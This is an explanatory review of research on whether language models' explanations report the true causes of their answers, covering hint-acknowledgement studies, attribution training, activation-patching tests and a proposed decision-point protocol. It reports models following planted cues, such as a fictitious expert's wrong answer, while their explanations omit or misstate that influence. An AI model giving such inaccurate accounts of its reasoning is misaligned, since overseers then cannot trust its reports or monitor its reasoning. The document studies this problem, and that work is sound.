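*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes experiments of this kind on people. In one, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another, people judged a job applicant from a file whose details the experimenters had varied, then said how much each detail had influenced them. Their answers mostly didn't match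 the real effects, but closely resembled the guesses of people who had never read the file.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using common theories about what influences people. These theories are sometimes right, so giving a correct reason doesn't prove that someone has observed their own decision.

### Asking with and without the planted cause

To test a basis report, researchers give a model the same question twice, once as it stands and once with a single addition, such as "A colleague thinks it's dengue." They record whether the answer changed and whether the model's explanation names the colleague. Suppose they do this for 200 medical questions and get these results (the numbers are invented):

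| | Colleague named | Colleague not named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Answer did not change | 14 | 126 | 140 |

The model named the colleague in half of the cases where the answer changed. A model that named the colleague in every reply would have scored 100% on that measure, so the bottom row matters too. In that row, the model correctly left the colleague out in 126 of 140 cases, or 90%. Averaging the two rates gives a balanced accuracy of 70%, compared with 50% for always or never naming the colleague.

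Some researchers instead use φ, the correlation between the answer changing and the explanation naming the factor:

φ = (30 × 126 − 30 × 14) / √(60 × 140 × 44 × 156) ≈ 0.44

The terms under the square root are the row and column totals. A φ of 1 means the model names the factor exactly when the answer changes, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

### Why one changed answer is weak evidence

Models pick tokens partly at random, so an answer can change even if the addition had no effect. If a model answers malaria 60% of the time and dengue 40% of the time regardless of what the colleague thinks, two runs will differ 48% of the time. Those pairs would go in the top row of the table, and an explanation that correctly left out the colleague would count as an omission.

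Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token. This makes the comparison repeatable, but when a model is nearly undecided, almost any extra words might change its answer. In one of their examples, "Jordan stayed late at the office" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". If the answer changes, the meaning of "secretly" may be responsible, but another adverb might have had the same effect.

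Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, keep the randomness and run each question four more times without the added suggestion. They call a suggestion influential if the model gives the suggested answer with it and in at most one of the four runs without it. They call it non-influential if the model rejects it or gives the suggested answer in at least three of those four runs. They exclude cases in between.

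This rule works well for answers the model usually gives anyway but badly for rare ones. Suppose a model answers dengue 10% of the time whether or not anyone suggests it. When it answers dengue after the suggestion, there is a 95% chance that dengue will appear at most once in the four runs without the suggestion, so researchers using the rule will nearly always attribute the answer to the suggestion. To fix this, they would also have to repeat the question with the suggestion and compare the two rates, because more runs without the suggestion wouldn't be enough.

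An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the suggestion may have strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim to measure only the answer's dependence on the suggestion, not everything the model drew on internally.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

Turpin and colleagues applied this approach to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2023. In one test, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

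In 2025, Anthropic used the same method on reasoning models, adding hints about the answer to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models, and their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates vary too much for any single one to describe reasoning models in general.

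How often models appear to acknowledge a hint also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning trace or the final answer. In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the final answer. The reverse was true in 0.5%, and 11.8% had no acknowledgement in either place. GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case in *Lie to Me*, acknowledging hints in 93.0% of its traces but none of its answers. Counting keywords can overstate acknowledgement, because a model can mention a professor's opinion in its trace without saying that the opinion decided its answer. Still, someone who sees only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements in these traces.

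*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports tests of 15 open-weight models with cues about a user's preferences. All 15 acknowledged the cue less often when it was in a software tool's output than when it was in the user's message. They also acknowledged it less often when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. A low score on one kind of cue may therefore reflect the kind of cue more than the model's access to its reasons.

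### Omissions and false attributions in current models

The hint studies mostly cover the top row of the table, cases where the hint had an effect. Zhou and colleagues scored both rows for eleven frontier models, using 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each prompt told the model to end its answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON:", naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". These are some of the results when the information was a user's suggested answer:

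| Model | Named an influential suggestion | Named a non-influential suggestion | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |

GPT-5 mini named more of the influential suggestions than any other model, but it also named nearly as many that had made no difference, so it did hardly better than chance. Most of the other models usually answered "none".

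The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better when the experimenters put an answer key in the system prompt, the part of the input where a developer gives instructions. It named the key in 92% of the cases where the key influenced its answer and in none of the cases where it didn't. When the experimenters put a more neutral note there instead, the model named the note in 100% of the cases where it influenced the answer, but also in 96% of the cases where it didn't.

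These models seldom followed a wrong suggestion, at most 5.9% of the time on trivia and 11.8% on misconceptions, so the figures for influential cases come from fairly few examples (126 for Opus 5.5). Some of those examples may be rare answers that the model would have given without the suggestion, in which case "none" was correct. Such mislabelling probably isn't the main problem, though, because small models that Zhou and colleagues trained on the task did far better under the same labelling rule.

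### Reporting the weight of each factor

An answer like "because of the trip" gives one reason, but many decisions depend on several factors to different degrees. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created decisions of this kind in *Self-Interpretability*. A correct report of the basis for one of these decisions is a set of numbers showing how much each factor counted.

They invented 100 characters who each made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. An option's score was

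score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where each a is the value of an attribute on a common scale and each w is its weight. The character always took the option with the higher score. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and condo A is 0.5 higher than condo B on the first and 0.6 higher on the second. If they are equal otherwise, A wins by 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.6 = 16 points.

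The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These conversations did not include the earlier choices, so the models couldn't infer the weights from them.

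The researchers next trained the models to report the weights correctly for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what someone like Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlations were:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and weights used | .84 | .87 |
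| Reported weights and weights used | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on reports | .74 | .75 |
| Original model's reports and the trained model's weights | .10 | −.01 |
| New characters, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

This is much better evidence than a plausible reason would be. Nisbett and Wilson's participants could draw on shared ideas about what makes a good applicant, but no one could use common sense to work out that Macbeth dislikes large condos. The original models had as much general information about condos as the trained ones, yet their reports were close to useless. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite .80 as the highest correlation found between the weights people report and those they use.

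The improvement for new characters is harder to interpret. The models' preferences in those cases came from general knowledge, so an outsider could guess some of them, and training may have made the models better at expressing such guesses as numbers. The experiment didn't include an outsider for comparison.

Plunkett and colleagues also do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might have made the models tend to describe their preference weights correctly as a side effect. In either case, the reports describe a lasting preference, not the cause of a particular decision.

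### Training explanations to match causes

Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to name an added factor exactly when it had changed the answer. The factors were either single inserted words, such as "secretly", or biased hints, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many explanations and training favours those that receive a reward. The reward was 1 if the explanation named a factor that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. They scored the explanations across a whole dataset with Phi-CCT, which is φ calculated as in the medical example.

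After training, the scores on inserted words were 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. On biased hints, the scores rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The skill carried over to new sets of questions, with scores of up to 0.691, but mostly not to the other type of factor. Llama reached 0.178 on biased hints after training only on inserted words, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

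These figures may be unreliable because Cheah and colleagues report exactly the same biased-hint scores for a different training method, which looks like a copying error in one place or the other. They also identified the influential factors before training and did not measure how much the models' decisions changed afterwards.

The other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a factor had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, scoring 0.537 and 0.552 on inserted words. But when asked to explain their answers, they still did not mention the factors and often gave generic explanations.

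Zhou and colleagues found a similar split. When they trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge a user's influence in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. Their own method, CREDIT, trains the final answer directly. They take a response the model has produced and rewrite only the "RELIED ON" line to match the measured influence. On a test set of 105 trivia questions, training on these corrected responses raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.80 to 0.90 for Qwen3-14B.

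Part of what the models learned was specific to the source. When a version of Qwen3-8B was trained only on user suggestions, its score for judging whether a tool's output had influenced it fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four sources fixed this and helped with some new sources, but hardly improved reports about notes in the system prompt.

The trained reports were also less consistent with the reasoning. When the trace contained a draft of the "RELIED ON" line, the final line contradicted it 26% of the time after training, compared with 2% before. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the final line was generally more accurate after training, but it means a reader can't assume the trace and the report confirm each other.

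### Comparing a model with an observer

An accurate reason may be one that anyone could have guessed. Zhou and colleagues considered a rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match. The rule uses no model, yet it scored between 0.76 and 0.89, mainly because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also scored only the answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule is no better than chance. On the same test set, training still raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.68 to 0.82. This rules out the simplest guess, but a better observer might still notice that the question was hard and infer that the model probably needed help. They say their evidence concerns accurate attribution, not introspection.

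A test of privileged access compares the model with an outside observer. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, using questions such as what the second character of a response would be.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that this result is limited, because the model could silently work out its response and then read off the second character. That would give it access to what it would say but not why. Even this could be useful for a basis report. A model that could work out what it would have answered without the colleague's remark could correctly say whether the remark mattered, though it would be running a new experiment on itself rather than recalling the first decision.

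Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. An observer model that works very differently from its target will predict it badly even if the target has no special access to itself, so the observer should be as similar to the target as possible.

They tested 21 open-weight models on pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave to the two sentences:

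direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If models have privileged access, model A's replies should predict A's own probabilities better than they predict a similar model B's.

The first task gave no evidence that models have privileged access to their own probabilities. One model's replies predicted another's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but a model's replies had no further advantage in predicting its own. Some of the models were near twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Their probabilities were so similar that any advantage within those pairs could only be small. But even less similar models from the same family were not significantly worse at predicting a model's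 probabilities than the model itself. A second task, which asked about the likely next word, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

The two results are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own outputs, while Song and colleagues asked models without this training about their knowledge of language. But the second study shows how easily a difference between models can look like introspection, so repeating Binder's experiment with nearly identical models would be more convincing than the original.

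### Asking before or after the answer

If a model has access to its reasons, it might lose some of that access once it has answered. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a self-published paper, is the only direct test of this here. It needs careful reading because its introduction still describes a timing effect that its results contradict.

Two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, estimated 30 quantities, such as the population of Senegal. Each prompt contained a misleading figure, about three times too high or too low. The models had to list anything in the prompt that "could bias" the estimate, either just before or just after they gave it. They listed the misleading figure 100% of the time when asked before and 99.4% when asked after. Both rates were so close to the maximum that this version of the test could hardly have detected an effect of timing.

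A second version asked the models to list only what had actually changed their estimate. The rates fell to 8.9% before the estimate and 5.0% after, so the wording mattered far more than the order. The models were somewhat selective, naming the figure in 41.7% of the 24 trials where their estimate had moved clearly towards it and in 4.5% of the other 336. This result is encouraging but fragile, because the trials came from only 60 combinations of model and question. In ordinary runs, without a request for a list, the figure clearly shifted the answer in only eight of those combinations, and in seven of these the model's typical answer was the misleading figure.

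Better prompt wording doesn't help every model. When Zhou and colleagues told untrained models to name information only if the answer would change without it, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose only from 0.49 to 0.51, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

In the Claude experiment, asking for a list of influences also reduced the misleading figure's average pull on the estimate by roughly half or more. Asking for a report can therefore change the decision, as it may have done for Isham's participants, who answered faster when they had to report a decision time. In both orders, the estimate and the list were in a single reply, so the experiment did not test what happens when a user asks for reasons in a later turn, after the reasoning has dropped out of context.

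## Testing whether an explanation uses the computation behind the answer

A model explaining an earlier answer may reuse the computation that produced it, or it may work only from the visible question and answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) looked for evidence of reuse inside four small open-weight models.

Each model received multiple-choice questions that began with a planted cue: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always a wrong option. Eftekharizadeh also asked every question without the cue and measured the cue's effect as the increase in how often the model answered X.

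The prompt then continued "Why did you choose (X)? Because" and the model completed the sentence. These are the results for 2,116 questions:

| Model | Effect of the cue on the answer | Explanations that named the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when it had resisted the cue (16.7% of cases) than when it had followed it (3.1%). The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have named the cue more often.

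### Using a cause without naming it

Suppose the expert says B, the model answers B, and its explanation is that B is the only option that fits the second clue. The model could have produced this explanation in two ways. It may have ignored the expert while explaining and argued for the answer it could see, or the expert's opinion may have led it to pick the second clue over the first.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a hint can shape the reasoning a model writes before its answer, even when that reasoning doesn't mention the hint. It uses causal mediation analysis to split the hint's effect on the answer into a part that passes through the written reasoning and a part that doesn't.

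Eftekharizadeh instead compared the model's activations while it explained the same answer, X, with two versions of the cue. The expert named X in one version and a different wrong option, X′, in the other. The paper acknowledges that changing the expert's choice also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer, so a difference in activations could reflect the disagreement rather than which option the expert named. The experiment also put X in the prompt as the model's answer even when the model had resisted the cue, so the model was sometimes defending a choice it had never made.

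### Effects concentrated in a few components

Researchers can disable or replace a model's components, such as its attention heads, one at a time and measure how much the output changes. In an earlier experiment with a different cue, Eftekharizadeh did this while Qwen3-1.7B was answering. The top 24 of 476 components carried 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as random sets of the same size with the same layers and component types. While the model was explaining, the top 24 carried 2.42 times as much as random sets.

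That may not be evidence that the explanation uses the cue through those 24 components, because some components matter for almost any fluent text and would rank highly even if they carried no information about the expert. The right comparison is with components that are equally important for text in general. Eftekharizadeh matched the random sets only on layer and type, so even a high ratio would not have ruled out that the 24 were simply important for any text.

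In any case, the ratio fell to 1.85 on a separate set of questions, and the effect was only 0.57 times its standard deviation. The study required at least 2 for both. These results mainly show that the measurement was too weak. The method can also miss a real pathway. When Eftekharizadeh scored the effect on the answer over the whole text instead of at one token, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28.

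### Activations carried from the answer to the explanation

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which Qwen3-1.7B answered into the run in which it explained, then measured the change in next-token probabilities just before the explanation began. A score of 1 means the probabilities moved as far as they do when the expert actually names X′ instead of X.

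Copying the activations moved them by 0.194, which might suggest that about a fifth of the cue's effect had carried over. But activations from another run might disturb the model whatever they contain. The control was to copy activations from a run in which the expert had named X′, and these moved the probabilities by 0.189. The average of the two results is the generic part of the effect, and half their difference is the part that depends on the cue:

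generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 = 0.1915

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025

Almost all of the effect was generic. Eftekharizadeh traced it to a misalignment that put activations from the expert's sentence onto unrelated words. In a corrected version with a neutral sentence of the same length, the cue-specific part was −0.0009, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.011. In another version, where the expert recommended an option that didn't exist, the generic part was −0.053, about ten times as large as in the corrected version, and the cue-specific part was still close to zero. The test used only 40 questions, and its interval does not rule out a real effect of about 2% of the full cue change.

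### A direction that reveals the cue

The main test used activations at the last token before the answer, which the model can still read through attention when it explains. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the activations with the expert naming X from those with the expert naming X′. A fit to many of these differences gave one vector for each option letter. Subtracting the vector for B from the vector for D then predicts how the activations will change when the expert says D instead of B. On questions left out of the fit, the accuracy of these predictions was

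R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared size of the actual changes)

An R² of 1 would be perfect, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.95 at layer 2. The other models scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

As with answer probes, a high R² doesn't show that the model uses the information. The expert's sentence is in the prompt, so the activations probably represent it somewhere. The cue influenced Llama-3.2-1B's answers less than half as much as Llama-3.2-3B's, yet R² was almost the same for both.

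To test for use, Eftekharizadeh erased the part of the activations that lay along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If the explanation depends on this information, erasing it should move the next-token probabilities towards what they would be if the expert had named X′.

Erasing any direction might have some effect, so the study used two controls, or nulls. One was a random direction with the same typical spread as the model's activations. The other was a direction that Eftekharizadeh fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the option labels, so that it should no longer show which option the expert had named.

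### Subtracting the effect of a matched null

The evidence for use of the cue is the difference between the two effects:

specificity = Δ(real intervention) − Δ(matched null)

Δ is the movement in next-token probabilities on the same scale as before, where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. For Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the real direction gave a Δ of 0.0028, the largest effect in the main test. Three repeats with newly drawn nulls gave these results (Eftekharizadeh subtracted before rounding):

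| Repeat | Δ, scrambled labels | Specificity | Δ, random direction | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0018 | 0.0011 | −0.0010 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0007 | −0.0003 | 0.0032 |
| 3 | 0.0017 | 0.0011 | −0.0007 | 0.0035 |

The result failed because the direction from scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The study had set a rule in advance that this share must be below 50%, even at the upper end of its confidence interval. Compared with the random direction alone, the result would have looked like a success, since specificity was reliably above zero in every repeat.

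Specificity against the scrambled labels was still reliably above zero in repeats 1 and 3, so the verdict depends on the 50% rule, and a small cue-specific effect remains possible. But the whole effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the direction had no detectable effect.

### The one result that passed

Eftekharizadeh also tried replacing the activations along the direction with their values when the expert names X′, instead of erasing them. In Llama-3.2-1B, this gave a Δ of 0.00047. The scrambled directions reproduced only 16–23% of it and the random ones 1–4%, so the result passed the rule in all three repeats.

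However, the edits were very different sizes. Setting every direction to length 1 doesn't equalise them, because the size of an edit depends on how much the activations differ along that direction. The real direction produced edits about three times as large as those from the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those from the random ones. If an edit's effect grew in proportion to its size, scrambled directions would reproduce roughly 40–65% of the real direction's effect at equal size, which would probably break the 50% rule. Eftekharizadeh reports that the test was passed but says the unequal edits prevent a clean causal interpretation.

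The edit sizes also suggest that the scrambled control may be too strict. Scrambling changes the labels, but the fit still combines the same activation differences, which all come from changing the expert's choice. A scrambled direction is therefore probably a mixture of real differences between cues. In the 1B model, changing the cue moved the activations at least four times as far along scrambled directions as along random ones, which fits this explanation. Erasing a scrambled direction in the 3B model may have removed some real information about the cue. If so, the 61–76% overstates how much of the effect was unrelated to the cue.

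### Why a failed control means "not established"

Eftekharizadeh counts an effect as support for the claim that the explanation uses the cue only if the effect exceeds its matched null, the edits are of comparable size, and the comparison isolates the cue from other changes. If an effect fails any of these tests, the claim is "not established", but this does not show that the explanation had no access to the cue.

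The edits changed one direction at one token in an early layer. The model could still read the expert's sentence directly in the prompt, and later layers could have carried the information in another form. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer based on how well the cue could be recovered there, but the model may use the cue in a different layer.

Changing the cue to name X′ instead of X slightly shifted the next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation, which would also be hard to reconcile with "no access". So the explanation was sensitive to something about the cue, possibly just its disagreement with the answer. The experiments don't show whether the explanation reused the computation behind the answer.

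Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, met the same problem with reasoning written before the answer. They added a false expert opinion to questions for DeepSeek-14B, then patched in activations from runs without it and measured how much this restored the correct answer:

restored share = (patched − hinted) / (clean − hinted)

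Each term is the model's preference for the correct answer over the hinted one. If it is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the patch has restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the preference lost to the hint. Patching a location that carries the hint's effect should restore more in cases where the hint changed the answer than in similar cases where it didn't. An initial scan found locations with this difference, but it disappeared in stricter tests, and none of the seven tests located the hint's effect. The researchers don't conclude that no mechanism exists. Most of the traces (73%) mentioned the expert, but that doesn't show how the expert's opinion affected the answer.

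### Changed probabilities and changed text

Suppose the model gives "the" a 40% chance of being the first word of its explanation and "it" a 35% chance, and an edit changes these to 38% and 37%. If the software always picks the most likely token, as it did in Eftekharizadeh's experiments, the model still writes "the". The whole explanation can stay the same even though the edit affected the computation.

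To see whether an edit reached the text, Eftekharizadeh generated explanations with and without it and scored each text, t:

z(t) = log P(t, if the expert names X′) − log P(t, if the expert names X)

The effect of the edit is the difference between the two scores, which is zero if the texts are identical. In one repeat with Llama-3.2-3B, the texts were identical in 1,987 of 2,010 comparisons. A deliberately large edit did change the text, so the procedure worked. Eftekharizadeh did not keep strengthening the test edits until the text changed, since that would have been a search for a favourable result.

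When an edit does change the text, the model may have been so close to tied between two words that almost any edit would have changed its choice. Erasing the real direction changed the score in 10 of 335 cases, and a control edit also changed it in three to five of those. An edit can also shift the probabilities without changing the explanation, so identical text doesn't show that the edit had no effect. Eftekharizadeh reports changes in both the probabilities and the text but judges specificity only from the probabilities.

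### Comparing how a model answers and how it explains

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used activation patching to compare the two computations as a whole. They replaced words in a question so that the model's answer changed, then restored the original activations one token and layer at a time. At each place, they recorded how much of the original answer's probability came back. Doing the same for the explanation gave a second map, and their score is the cosine similarity of the two:

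score = (A·E) / (|A| |E|)

A and E are the maps for the answer and the explanation, written as lists of numbers. A score of 1 means the two have the same pattern, and 0 means their patterns are unrelated. The experiments covered Gemma 2 models of three sizes on three tasks. The chat version scored higher than the base version in all nine comparisons. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.51 for the chat models and from −0.06 to 0.39 for the base models. The base models received three worked examples in each prompt and the chat models received none, which may account for some of the difference.

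The maps could also be similar because the same words matter for anything the model writes about the question. One could test this by comparing the answer's map with the map for some other text, such as a summary of the question. Yeo and colleagues report no such comparison, so a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret.

*NeuroFaith* (2025) criticises earlier methods of this kind for locating the relevant components without examining what they represent. It tests whether the concepts named in an explanation influence the model's prediction internally. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looks for internal features that are active both when a model predicts an answer and when it writes its reasoning. Removing these shared features had a much larger effect than three of the control conditions, and the effect was similarly large for prediction and reasoning. This is good evidence that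 prediction and reasoning share features, but a test of a particular reason would also have to show that the features represent that reason.

Atkinson and colleagues compared models whose reports were known to be accurate or inaccurate. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of fictional characters, as in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, without training it to report the characters' preferences. Early in training, the preference weights the model used correlated at 0.82 with those assigned to the characters, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those it used. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

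The researchers then trained small add-ons for new characters on top of the early and late versions, and kept 32 pairs in which both made good choices but only the late one reported accurately. For each add-on, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns' similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Patching supported this result, because when the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the accurate reporters needed 8–12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the other task.

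The two groups' scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues say that low similarity is not strong evidence against an accurate report. Every accurate reporter was also built on the later version of the model, so this comparison can't fully separate accuracy from the effects of longer training.

### Accurate reports that rest on correlated signals

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "causal bypass" for cases where a model's report is accurate but doesn't depend on the internal state it describes. Suppose a neuron, one of the small units inside a layer, is usually active on place names. A model asked for the neuron's value at "Ghana" could give a high number because Ghana is a place, without using the neuron. To detect this, researchers can set the neuron to a low value and check whether the reported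 number falls.

Tang and colleagues trained small models to report the values of neurons, attention weights and other internal signals. After ordinary training, the reports closely followed the natural values. But when the researchers replaced the values, reports about late layers at earlier tokens were no better than chance. Reports about early layers were more accurate, with correlations of up to 0.86. Models are similarly best at locating injections in early layers.

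They then included replaced values in the training. The quantity that training minimised was roughly

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + (penalty for changing normal behaviour)

where w sets the balance between the two errors. Reports now followed the replaced values much better and remained about as accurate on natural ones. They also held up better on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The skill carried over to new token positions but not to neurons or layers the model hadn't trained on. For neurons, the researchers also trained a new output that produced the number directly, so these were not reports in words.

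A model trained to report its commitment point could learn a similar shortcut. If answers to mathematical questions usually settle late and tool choices settle early, the model could report that point fairly accurately from the type of question alone.

The classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the input alone also matched or beat models on a second task. Each model had to predict labels for how strongly it kept to a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. The classifiers were given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". On one set of labels from Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 57% and the model scored 48%.

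A model's report may change when researchers alter an internal state and still not be specific to that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines models' numerical ratings of their own emotion-like states. Steering the activations moved the ratings as expected, but the rating for one emotion often tracked the probe for a different emotion more closely than its own probe. The ratings also mostly reflected activations from after the question, which the question itself had changed. Those would be the wrong activations to measure for a report about an earlier decision.

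## Designing a test of a model's reported decision point

Researchers can measure roughly when a model's answer settled, so they could ask the model, "After which sentence had you settled on your answer?" and compare its reply with the measurement. Reports of emotion-like states are harder to check because there is no agreed way to measure those states. No published study appears to have tested reported decision points in ordinary reasoning this way, although all the parts of such a test exist.

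The closest work covers what models report about other aspects of their behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine kinds of question, such as whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. None of the questions is about when a model decided, but the scoring method would work for timing too. It subtracts the score of a dummy predictor, which always gives the most common or average answer, from each model's score. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a predictor that always answers "no change" is right 95% of the time without using any information about the particular case. For timing, the dummy predictor might always answer "sentence 25".

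### Indirect evidence from confidence reports

There is some reason to think that timing reports might carry a usable signal. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to it, which meant that a fictitious user would see it, or abstained. "Commitment" here means standing by an answer and has nothing to do with a place in a trace. Kumaran used AUC to measure how well the ratings predicted the later choice and how well they predicted whether the answer was right:

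gap = AUC for the later choice − AUC for correctness

Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, the gap averaged 0.16, so the ratings predicted what the model would do better than they predicted whether it was right. When Kumaran instead calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens, the gap was close to zero.

Even if the ratings only estimated correctness, a model could produce a gap by abstaining whenever its rating fell below some cutoff. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In one of them, Gemma 4 31B, a probe on activations from just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain, predicted the choice with an AUC of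 0.94. The AUC was only 0.68 for activations from the end of the question, before the model answered.

These findings show that a self-report can reflect an internal state that predicts behaviour, but not that a model keeps any record of where in its reasoning it settled. They also show, as Kumaran points out, that the state may not be the one the report seems to describe. A timing report could mislead in this way if the model named a late sentence whenever it was unsure. A test should therefore also collect a confidence rating and check whether the reported sentence follows the rating more closely than it follows the measured point.

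### The protocol

The test needs a model whose activations researchers can read, and several hundred traces whose answers settle at widely different places. The steps are:

1. Let the model reason and answer without telling it that a question about timing will follow, since it might reason differently if it expected one.
2. Measure the commitment point by forced answering after every sentence, and again with a probe.
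3. Ask the model after which sentence it had settled. Allow "before the first sentence", "not until I answered" and "I can't tell" as replies.
4. Calculate the signed error.
5. In other traces, alter the activations at a known sentence, ask the model where the change was, and work out its average error.
6. Give the same text to an observer and ask when the writer had settled.
7. Repeat with different wordings and after different delays.

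The question should include a numbered list of the trace's sentences so that the model can identify one by number. This is better than numbering the sentences in the trace itself, which would change the text and therefore the activations.

The wording matters because "settled" could mean more than one event. Researchers could also ask, "At which sentence did you first lean towards your answer?" The correct reply is the first sentence at which the final answer led, which may be well before the last switch. A model with a stock reply would probably give the same number to both questions. In *The Self-Report Inversion*, the small study of Claude models, wording mattered far more than order, so a result from one wording may not hold for another.

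A test could vary the delay by asking the model about its decision point immediately, after several thousand tokens of unrelated conversation, or after the software has removed the trace. In the last case, the model has only the original question and its answer to work from. If its reports are just as accurate without the trace, they probably rest on general knowledge of which questions take longer to settle.

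### Making the second measure independent

A second measure is useful only if it can give a different result from the first. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise whether an answer was temporary or final, but they took the training labels from forced answers, so the probes would have learned any errors in those answers. A probe for this test should instead be trained on other questions to predict the model's final answer, as the probes in *Reasoning Theater* were. It would also need Han and colleagues' check that it isn't just detecting the option the model is about to mention.

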